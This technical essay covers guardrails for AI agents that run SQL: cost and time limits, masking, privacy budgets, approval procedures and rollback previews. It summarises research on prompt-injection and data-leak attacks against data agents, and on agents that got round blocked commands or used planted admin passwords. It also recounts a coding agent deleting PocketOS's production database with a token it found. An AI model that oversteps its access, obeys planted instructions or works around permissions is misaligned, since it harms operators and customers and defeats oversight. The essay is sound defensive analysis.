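Suppose the shop records every page view on its website in a BigQuery table of 8 tebibytes. To see what the table looks like, an agent might select all columns with a limit of ten rows. Once the free tebibyte is used up, this query costs 8 × $6.25 = $50, because the limit doesn't normally reduce the amount of data read. A dozen variations on it cost $600. Selecting a single column that holds 2% of the data costs $1. For viewing sample rows, Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* recommends the preview functions, which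 are free.

The cost of a query also depends on the storage format. AWS's price page for *Amazon Athena*, a similar service, gives the example of a 3-terabyte text file with four columns of equal size. A query that needs only one column still costs $15, the price of reading the whole file, because Athena can't read part of a text row.

The tool can attach a maximum number of billed bytes to each query instead of requesting a free dry run and checking its estimate. BigQuery then makes the estimate itself and rejects the query at no charge if the estimate exceeds the maximum. With a maximum of 100 gibibytes, no query can cost more than about 61 cents. The tool sets the maximum in the request, outside the SQL text, so an agent that controls only the text can't raise it.

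This estimate is more reliable than a planner's cost estimate because the column sizes are known. It can be too high for clustered tables, where BigQuery stores rows with similar values together and can skip the parts a query doesn't need. Google Cloud warns that the cap may then block a query that would have stayed below it.

A cap on bytes limits how much data a query reads, which can differ greatly from how much work it does. In BigQuery, the orders table would take up around 200 megabytes, and call D would cost less than a cent measured by bytes read. BigQuery has separate limits for such queries, including a six-hour maximum running time.

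### Limits while the query runs

A timeout can stop a long query without relying on any estimate. PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` cancels a statement that runs longer than a set number of milliseconds, and is off by default. With a limit of 30 seconds, PostgreSQL would cancel call D after it had processed about 30 million pairs.

Any role can change this setting for its own session, as the attack on Anthropic's reference server showed, so the tool should set it again before each call. A single statement can't extend its own time limit, because PostgreSQL starts the timer before running it. MySQL's `max_execution_time` is weaker because it covers only SELECT statements and a hint inside the statement can override it.

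The tool can also keep its own timer, which no SQL can change. When the time is up, the tool has to send the server a request to cancel the query, because the server may keep running it if the tool just stops waiting.

Timeouts stop some legitimate reports before they finish, and the work done so far is lost. They also don't necessarily save money. A canceled BigQuery query can cost as much as a completed one, according to Google Cloud, so the cap on billed bytes is needed to limit spending.

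**Locks.** In PostgreSQL, a plain SELECT lets other users change rows, but it holds a weak lock on the table until its transaction ends. If a developer tries to add a column to the orders table while call D is running, the developer's command has to wait for call D. Every later query on the table, including those from the shop's website, then waits behind that command, so a read can stop the whole shop from working.

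PostgreSQL's `lock_timeout` limits how long a session waits for a lock. The developer should set it, so that the command fails after a few seconds of waiting and the website's queries can proceed. Setting it for the agent wouldn't help, because the agent already has its lock. The agent's statement timeout limits how long that lock lasts, but only if the tool ends the transaction after each call. If the transaction stays open while the language model generates its next step, the lock remains too.

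PostgreSQL's `work_mem` sets how much memory one sorting step can use before it moves data to temporary files. A complex query can have many such steps, so the setting doesn't cap the query's total memory. `temp_file_limit` caps the disk space each server process can use for temporary files, and a role needs a superuser's permission to change it. PostgreSQL has no quota for processor time, but an operator can limit the server's use of processors through the operating system. SQL Server's Resource Governor, which is separate from the query governor, can limit the processor time and memory of a group of sessions.

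BigQuery customers can pay for computing capacity, measured in slots (virtual processors), instead of bytes. The cheapest edition costs $0.04 per slot-hour. At that rate, an operator who allows at most 100 slots can't spend more than $96 a day on them. A runaway query then slows the company's other queries but doesn't raise that maximum.

### How the limits compare

| Limit | When it acts | Unit | Who can change it | How it errs |
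|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL planner cost, checked by the tool | Before | Arbitrary units | The tool's operator | Wrong row counts, and functions look cheap |
| SQL Server query governor | Before | Nominal seconds | Any user, for their own connection | Relies on the planner's estimate |
| BigQuery maximum billed bytes | Before | Bytes | The program that sends the query | Too strict for clustered tables, and ignores computation |
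| PostgreSQL `statement_timeout` | During | Milliseconds | Any role, for its own session | Ends long but useful reports |
| PostgreSQL `lock_timeout` | During | Milliseconds of waiting | Any role, for its own session | Doesn't limit how long a query holds its own locks |
| PostgreSQL `temp_file_limit` | During | Kilobytes of disk | Superusers and roles they authorize | Ignores memory and processor time |
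| Row cap in the tool | As rows come back | Rows | The tool's operator | Leaves most of the work undone by no one but the server, and cuts off answers |

For an agent on PostgreSQL, the timeout is the first limit to set. It works even when the planner's estimate is wrong, and it covers time spent inside functions. A check on the planner's cost estimate is a useful addition because it rejects the worst queries before they run.

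All of these limits apply to one query at a time, and an agent can send hundreds. Ijaz's system treats an empty result as a failure and has the model write another query, up to five times in his tests, so a correct query that finds nothing can set off several more. The system has no timeout, though he suggests adding one. BigQuery lets an administrator cap the bytes processed per day, for a whole project or for each user. But if all employees share the agent's account, they also share one user's cap, and one person's long analysis can use up the day's allowance for everyone.

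### What call E discloses

Call E takes a fraction of a second and uses very few resources, so a row cap is the only one of these limits that would affect it. The harm depends on where the 200,000 addresses go. The tool may write them to a log. The application sends them to the language model, which may run on another company's servers, and the agent may copy them into a report or save them in memory for use in later conversations. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, argue that checking the final answer misses these intermediate copies.

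Before the first question in a chat, Ijaz's system fetches sample rows from every table and sends them to the model so that the model can describe the data. With the shop's database, this would send customers' addresses off the server even if the user only wanted to know the number of open orders.

Whether call E is acceptable also depends on who is asking, as with the marketing staff and the warehouse worker who share one account. Lahjouji and Colaco call this contextual integrity, which means judging a disclosure by its sender, its recipient and the norms of the situation. The SQL text contains none of these, so a read may need a person's approval before it runs, even though it changes nothing. That person needs different information than for a write, chiefly which columns the result contains, how many people it concerns and who will receive it.

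### Column restrictions and masking

Withholding permission on the `email` column stops call E and queries that use `email` only in a condition. If a tool instead removes the column from results, the agent can still find out whether a particular address belongs to a customer by filtering on it.

Masking shows part of a value or a substitute for it. This view keeps the first letter and the domain of each address:

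```
CREATE VIEW sales.customer_contacts AS
SELECT customer_id,
       left(email, 1) || '***@' || split_part(email, '@', 2) AS email
FROM sales.customers;
```

The agent gets SELECT on the view and no permission on the original column. It can still count customers by email provider, but it can't email them. The mask gives little protection to customers who have their own domain, because they are easy to identify from `a***@` and the domain. A stronger mask would also hide the domain, but then the agent couldn't count customers by provider. Lahjouji and Colaco see this conflict in every such transformation, since one strong enough to protect the data can also ruin the task.

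SQL Server can mask values in query results, but conditions in the query still apply to the real values. Someone who can write their own queries can narrow down a masked salary by testing whether it is above various amounts. Masking through a view prevents this, because a condition on the view's column applies only to the masked text.

### When permitted answers add up

People can sometimes work out a hidden value from totals they are allowed to see. Suppose the shop bars the agent from reading individual salaries but lets it read monthly payroll totals. In March, the total for 40 employees was $200,000. In April, after one person joined, it was $206,000. Anyone who sees both totals can infer that the new employee earns about $6,000 a month. A rule that every total must cover at least ten people doesn't prevent this, because these totals cover 40 and 41.

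Wang and colleagues tested how readily data agents disclose protected information through such combinations. They ran 350 hostile inputs, 25 for each of 14 kinds of attack, against four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. BigQuery's agent can't run Python, so it received only 275. They also ran DB-GPT on other language models, which brought the total to 3,075 tests.

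The table gives success rates for four of the 14 kinds. A leak counted as a success if it had any unauthorized effect. An attack on resources counted if the agent used more than five times as many tokens or as much time as it did for a harmless request.

| Kind of attack | Open-source agents | BigQuery | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through a user's series of permitted questions | 8–44% | 12% | 0% |
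| Leak through steps that the agent plans itself | 20–40% | 12% | 4% |
| One valid but costly query | 4–60% | 12% | 24% |
| Many steps of little value | 4–68% | 16% | 76% |

With 25 inputs of each kind, a single success changes a rate by four percentage points, so small differences mean little. The lowest open-source rates also make the software look safer than it is, because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, which kept the attacks from reaching it.

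The Databricks column supports the earlier point about limits on single queries. Attacks that used one resource-heavy query succeeded against its agent in 24% of tests, while attacks that used long chains of light steps succeeded in 76%. The agent resisted leaks much better, and it often cited its policy when it blocked an attempt to make it break its rules. The choice of language model also affected leaks, though none of the models stopped both kinds tested. When the researchers ran DB-GPT with three other models, leaks through the agent's own steps fell from 40% to between 4% and 8%, and leaks through a user's questions fell from 44% to between 16% and 32%.

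### Query budgets

Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's operator has to track what a whole session has disclosed. The crudest way is to limit how many questions a person may ask about a protected table, but in the payroll example two questions were enough to disclose protected information.

Differential privacy is more exact. The database adds enough random noise to each total that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the likely answers. If nobody at the shop earns more than $10,000 a month, a common choice is to add or subtract $10,000 on average. The payroll total is then off by about 5%, which is tolerable for planning, and the difference between March and April no longer reveals the new employee's salary.

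But repeating a query lets an agent average out the noise. If it could ask for the April total 100 times and got fresh noise each time, the average would be off by only about a tenth as much as a single answer. Each answer therefore uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and the database refuses further questions when the budget runs out. Lahjouji and Colaco list maintaining such a budget over an agent's whole session as an open problem in the field. The budget probably has to belong to a person rather than a session, because otherwise anyone could renew it by starting a new chat. Even then, two colleagues with separate budgets could combine their answers to reduce the noise further.

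Adding noise doesn't work for call E because a newsletter needs the exact addresses. For such data, Lahjouji and Colaco favor information-flow control, in which each value keeps a label through later steps. The shop could label the addresses as customer contacts and let the agent pass them only to the newsletter tool. This is the only mechanism in their survey that addresses both leaks from combined answers and inferences across sessions. The application must track labeled data even after the model has summarized or reworded it, which an ordinary SQL tool doesn't do.

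## How should the checks be combined to decide which calls need approval?

A tool that runs an agent's SQL has to predict what a call will do, so that it can decide whether to ask a person for approval first. It also has to limit what the call can do in case that prediction is wrong. A guard that inspects the SQL text can make the prediction, while the database's permissions, transaction modes and timeouts set the limits.

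The tool can back up the guard's labels with database permissions by keeping two connections. The reading connection logs in under a read-only role and opens a read-only transaction for each call. The writing connection uses a role with a few narrow write permissions. The tool sends calls labeled as reads over the reading connection, so a write mislabeled as a read normally causes an error instead of an unapproved change. The tool uses the writing connection only for calls that somebody has approved.

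This arrangement doesn't stop expensive queries or disclosure, because the reading connection allows both. The procedure needs separate steps for them.

### A decision procedure

Each call has one of three outcomes: the tool runs it, asks a person, or refuses it.

1. Parse the text with the server's own parser. Refuse unless it contains exactly one statement.
2. Refuse any statement type that the agent has no reason to use. The shop might permit SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE and refuse everything else, including GRANT, COPY, SET and DROP.
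3. Look up every function, operator and view in a list that somebody has reviewed. The call is a write if it contains INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE, or uses something that the list marks as writing. It is a read if it contains only parts of a search and the list marks everything it uses as reading. Otherwise its effects are unknown.
4. For a read, refuse if the estimated cost is above the limit. Ask if the call uses a protected column, such as `email`. Otherwise run it on the reading connection with a timeout.
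5. For a write, refuse an UPDATE or DELETE that has no WHERE clause. Run the call if it falls under a standing approval, for example for one reviewed function. Otherwise ask.
6. For unknown effects, ask someone who can read the function's code. If nobody answers, refuse.

The sixth step is as cautious as the Model Context Protocol's defaults for unlabeled tools. It need not produce many approval prompts, because the reviewer's answer applies to every call to the function. The reviewer has to answer again only if someone changes the function or the triggers it fires.

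Other designs also treat uncertainty as a reason to ask for approval. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a language model scores the risk of a request and its own uncertainty, and the system approves the request automatically only if both scores are below their thresholds. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, turns permitted writes into drafts for a person to review, unless an operator has enabled automatic execution for a limited time.

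The right person to ask depends on the question and may not be the agent's user. A developer can judge an unknown function, and a warehouse manager can judge whether order 1001 has shipped.

### What each check does with the six calls

The table assumes a parser whose function list contains only `count`, a PostgreSQL role that can run new functions by default, and a limit of 10 million units on the planner's estimated cost. Each check's column shows its result when used alone, and the last column shows the result of the whole procedure.

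| Call | Parser with allowlists | Read-only transaction | Read-only role | Hot standby | Cost limit | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: count open orders | Accepts | Runs | Runs | Runs | Accepts | Run |
| B: delete old orders | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Ask |
| C: customer summary | Refuses | Fails at the log entry | Runs and writes | Fails at the log entry | Accepts | Ask once, then run |
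| D: join without a condition | Accepts | Runs | Runs | Runs | Refuses | Refuse |
| E: list email addresses | Accepts | Runs | Runs if the role can read `email` | Runs | Accepts | Ask |
| F: mark one order as shipped | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Ask |

The checks conflict most on call C. Its function isn't on the parser's list, and its INSERT fails in a read-only transaction or on a standby. The role lets it write under the owner's permissions, and its plan appears to require little work. The shop wants the lookup to succeed and leave a log entry, but none of the checks gives that result. Once a developer has reviewed the function, the tool can run it on the writing connection under a role allowed to execute it.

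Only the cost limit stops call D, because the other checks cover changes or permissions. For call E, the shop can deny the reading role access to the `email` column and run the call under a different role after someone approves it. If the guard then misses the column, perhaps because the agent wrote `SELECT *`, the query fails and returns no addresses.

Four checks block both B and F, each by a different mechanism, so if one fails, the others can still block the call. For example, the flaw in pgAdmin's assistant disabled its read-only transaction, but a read-only role would still have blocked a DELETE.

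However, all four treat deleting thousands of orders the same as changing one order. An operator who wants the agent to make some changes to the database needs a finer distinction.

### Is database enforcement enough?

For an agent that only answers questions, the database's own controls are nearly enough. A read-only role, a read-only transaction and a timeout cover most of the risk, and the server that enforces them also runs the statement, so there is no second interpretation to conflict with. A parser adds code that can fail, as Postgres MCP Pro's did, and a list of functions to maintain. Ijaz relies on a read-only connection and considers it more reliable than instructions in the model's prompt alone. Bogdanov and colleagues instead block nine kinds of statement before execution, including INSERT, DROP and TRUNCATE. Neither design needs an approval step for writes, because neither permits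 them.

The case for a parser is stronger when the agent is allowed to write to the database. An agent with permission to update the `status` column can change one order or all 2 million, and the database has no setting that requires approval before an update runs.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compared the two approaches by running scripted mistakes without a language model. They tested a role that could change rows but not table definitions, and an administrator's account behind a denylist of text patterns. The table shows six of the nine classes of mistake they tested. Each case is one mistake on PostgreSQL, MySQL or MariaDB that would have caused permanent loss if nothing had stopped it.

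| Kind of mistake | Cases | Stopped by the role | Stopped by the denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Running a cleanup on production instead of the test data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Using a form written to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The denylist's perfect score on updates is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. The same people wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week, and they included a rule for exactly the error in those updates, a missing WHERE clause. They also develop a database tool. The role's score of zero, however, follows from how permissions work and would apply to any agent permitted to update the table. Neither approach caught the cleanup on the wrong data, because it was an ordinary, permitted deletion.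 A person might notice that mistake if the prompt shows the database's name.

A parser can also reject a call before the call takes a lock or runs a function, and it can return a clearer error than a standby's misleading one about SELECT. This matters because agents react to refusals. Kaya and colleagues gave live agents a task about freeing disk space. After the role's permissions blocked TRUNCATE or DROP TABLE, the agent used DELETE to remove rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In another task, agents tried to log in under guessed account names in 127 of 288 trials, all without success. The models were small, and the study didn't test whether clearer errors would have changed their behavior.

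The database should enforce business rules for writes where possible. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote SQL for changes that had to respect six rules. When the prompt stated the rules, the models added more checks, but these varied between attempts. In several cases the SQL contained placeholders that would have silently corrupted the data. If a shop never wants to ship a cancelled order, a trigger that rejects the change is safer than relying on every generated UPDATE to check for it.

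### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the shop's agent sends 500 calls a day, of which 20 are writes. If the guard flags every write and wrongly flags 5% of the 480 reads, the person approving calls sees 44 prompts a day, 24 of them needless, and may start approving calls without reading them. At an error rate of 1%, there are about five needless prompts a day.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They also consider it impractical for people to approve every step an SQL agent takes.

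A needless refusal often disrupts people less than a needless prompt, because an agent can add a missing WHERE clause or replace an unlisted function by itself in a few seconds. The tool should therefore refuse when the agent can fix the problem, and ask when a person has information that the guard lacks. It should also limit the number of attempts, so that an agent can't keep rewriting a call until some version gets through.

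Kaya and colleagues found that narrow permissions made agents only modestly less useful. On the databases where they could measure the effect, success on ordinary tasks fell by at most nine percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Critics often object that guardrails make agents less useful, and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) also reports this objection. The findings on narrow permissions don't cover parsers, whose function lists can cause more refusals.

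An operator should record how often people approve each kind of prompt. If people approve every request of one kind for a month, the shop may need a standing approval for those requests, or people may have stopped reading the prompts. Reviewing a sample of the approved calls can show which is true.

### Ranking writes

Some writes deserve more attention than others, and the easiest sign to check for is a missing WHERE clause. `UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped'` marks every order as shipped, almost certainly by mistake. The parser can detect that the UPDATE node has no condition, and the tool can then refuse the call and tell the agent to add one.

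The presence of a WHERE clause is much weaker evidence of how many rows a call affects, since `WHERE order_id > 0` probably matches every order too. The tool therefore also needs the number of rows. It can get an estimate from EXPLAIN or count the rows that match the same condition with a SELECT, which is slower but exact at the moment it runs.

Recoverability is harder to judge because it depends on preparations outside the call. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the four relational databases they tested could undo a committed mistake without preparation. On PostgreSQL, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss without preparation, but none did when there was a backup and a log of later changes. However, the backup was fresh, and no customers placed orders between the backup and the mistake. Restoring a real shop's database to an earlier time would also remove every legitimate order placed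 since then.

A simpler precaution is to save the old version of each affected row in the same transaction as the write. The agent's role must not be able to change that copy. In the live tests without restricted permissions, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent destroyed only a backup table stored beside the original. The instructions for one task almost called for this, since they told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list.

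Assuming that call B matches 40,000 orders, the shop could rank its writes like this:

| Write | Rows changed | How to undo it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call C, before the fraud check | 1 new log row | The shop wants to keep the row | Run after one review |
| Call F | 1 | Restore the old status | Ask |
| Call B | 40,000 | Restore the saved rows or a backup | Ask, and show the count |
| UPDATE without WHERE | 2 million | Restore the saved rows or a backup | Refuse |
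| DROP TABLE | The whole table | Restore a backup | Refuse |

A change to only one row can still have a large effect. For example, one row in a settings table may control the tax rate for every sale. The shop should list such tables separately and always ask for approval before changing them.

### Previewing a write by rolling it back

A tool can find out what a write does by running it in a transaction, counting the changes and rolling it back. In PostgreSQL, a preview of call F could look like this:

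```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '10s';
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE order_id = 1001;
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
ROLLBACK;
```

The last query lists the rows that the transaction has inserted, updated and deleted in each table, including changes made by triggers. For call C, it would show one insertion in the access log and one update in `lookup_counts`. A person can understand this result much faster than the function's code.

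Previewing a write is dangerous because the tool runs it before anybody has approved it. A second statement that commits would make the write permanent, as in the attack on pgAdmin. The tool should therefore preview only text that has passed the parser, and send it through the protocol that allows only one statement.

ROLLBACK also leaves some effects in place:

- If a trigger emails the customer, the preview of call F announces an order that is still in the warehouse, and the approved call sends a second email.
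- As after any rollback, counters keep their new values, and session-level advisory locks and changes in other databases remain.
- The preview of a large update leaves unused row versions in the table until VACUUM removes them, and other users who want to change the same rows have to wait while it runs.
- In MySQL and MariaDB, commands such as DROP TABLE commit immediately. Kaya and colleagues dropped a table inside a transaction and then rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not.

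A preview can also miss the effects of some PostgreSQL triggers that are deferred until commit, because it never commits. The tool can make these triggers run early with `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE`. Functions that reach outside the database are safer to test on a disposable branch without network access.

### Tying the approval to the call

The data can change between the preview and the approved call. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested this on PostgreSQL by having another program change the data during that gap. Checking the data beforehand and then writing produced unsafe changes in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as writing without any check. Because the researchers forced the data to change during the gap, the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The tests do show that a preview can't replace a condition in the write itself, such as `AND status = 'open'`,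 or a last check of the row count before the commit.

An approval can also fail to match the call. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action the product carried out. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. He proposes that the service making a change should check for a current approval of that exact change when it commits.

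For SQL, the tool can store the approved text, its parameter values, the database's name and the role. The values matter because `UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE order_id = $1` looks the same for every order. Each approval should work once and expire after a few minutes. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes similar checks before irreversible actions, including one for whether an earlier approval can be reused, but hasn't yet compared how they perform in deployment.

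### Risk labels from a language model

AskDB, a database assistant built on Google's Gemini models, leaves the classification to the model. The agent labels each request as low or high risk (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025, *AskDB*). High risk covers any command that changes data, any query on a table that may be large or sensitive, and vague requests such as "clean up old logs". For these, the agent must present a plan and wait for the user to approve it. It asks for approval twice before running TRUNCATE or DROP.

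These rules cover cases that a read/write label would miss. They would probably stop call E, because the model looks for personal information by meaning rather than by a fixed list of column names. But they might also stop call A, since the orders table is large. For a broad query like call D, AskDB prompts the user for the columns they need, but this wouldn't reduce the 4 trillion pairs. To catch call C, the model would have to inspect the function.

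Phan and colleagues mainly tested whether AskDB answered questions correctly. It got 89.8% of 98 questions right on Spider, a standard set of text-to-SQL tasks. A simulated user approved whatever the agent asked to do. The results therefore don't show how accurate the risk labels are, or whether a real user would reject a bad plan.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested a related skill in models, recognizing when a user lacks permission to see the answer to a question. They gave each database four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables and columns. A model saw the question, the database's structure and the role's permissions, and had to answer in SQL or deny access. The tests covered 153 databases from Spider and 80 from BIRD, a harder set.

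In the direct arrangement, one model decided whether to refuse the request and wrote the SQL. In the two-step arrangement, one model wrote the SQL and another checked it against the permissions. The table gives F1 scores for refusals when the prompt contained no worked examples. F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that were refused, with 1 being a perfect score.

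| Model | Spider, direct | Spider, two steps | BIRD, direct | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The separate checker helped every model, but not enough to serve as a security limit. With two steps on Spider, GPT-4o-mini still let through about 14% of the forbidden requests, and about 11% of its refusals were wrong. Longer permission lists lowered scores, with GPT-4o-mini's two-step score on BIRD falling from 0.90 to 0.69. Training Mistral on the task raised its Spider score to 0.933, but it reached only 0.663 on BIRD.

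These are old and mostly small models, and current ones may do much better. The study also tested permissions to read tables and columns, so it doesn't measure how well models separate reads from writes. Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program to find the correct answers by comparing each query with the role's permissions. When a program can settle the question exactly, as one did here, using a model adds errors and delay.

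A model is more useful for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a deletion fits what the user asked for. It should be able to require approval for a call that the other checks would allow, but never to waive approval that they require. Those checks then still apply if an attacker's text misleads the model.

### Keeping query results away from the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a different design for an SQL agent that also writes Python to analyze its results. The model writes the query and the analysis code before either one runs, and it never sees the data, so an instruction that a customer has hidden in a delivery note can't influence the next SQL call.

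Tests by Kaya and colleagues show why this could help. They planted a note in the database telling AI assistants to delete every cancelled order. On the four SQL databases with the most exposure, PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse, agents that read the note obeyed it in 35–48% of trials.

The disadvantage is that the agent can't see that a result is empty and repair its query, and much of an agent's usefulness comes from doing so. The design also doesn't protect against harmful user requests or the model's own mistakes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore combine it with database access rights and a sandbox for the Python code.

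A shop that needs the repairs could adopt a weaker version. Once the agent has read text written by customers, the tool suspends standing approvals for the rest of the session and requires approval for every write. It should also block tools that send data elsewhere, since hidden instructions can lead the agent to leak data as well as delete it.

### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent can delete a database without making a SQL call. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one request to the hosting provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect a car.

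Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* gives the PocketOS founder's account of a deletion by an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It then found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database and its backups. When the founder asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It wrote this explanation after the deletion, so the explanation isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

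None of the checks in this procedure would have prevented the deletion. The guard had no SQL to parse, and a database role doesn't limit what the hosting company's API can do to the disk that stores the database.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, explains that the company's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had given the same explanation to another customer, whose volume disappeared on 13 April. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. The company also began delaying the deletion of backups.

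The delay can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that deletions weren't working and kept repeating them because the volumes still appeared in the list. The volumes were waiting for the 48 hours to pass. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the API's response should show that the deletion is pending and when it will become final.

A delay limits the damage after an agent has used a powerful credential, but keeping the credential out of reach is better. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with restricted accounts saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that their own account couldn't make. Operators should likewise keep hosting tokens out of any file or table the agent can read, restrict each token to a single task, and store backups under an account the agent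 can't access.
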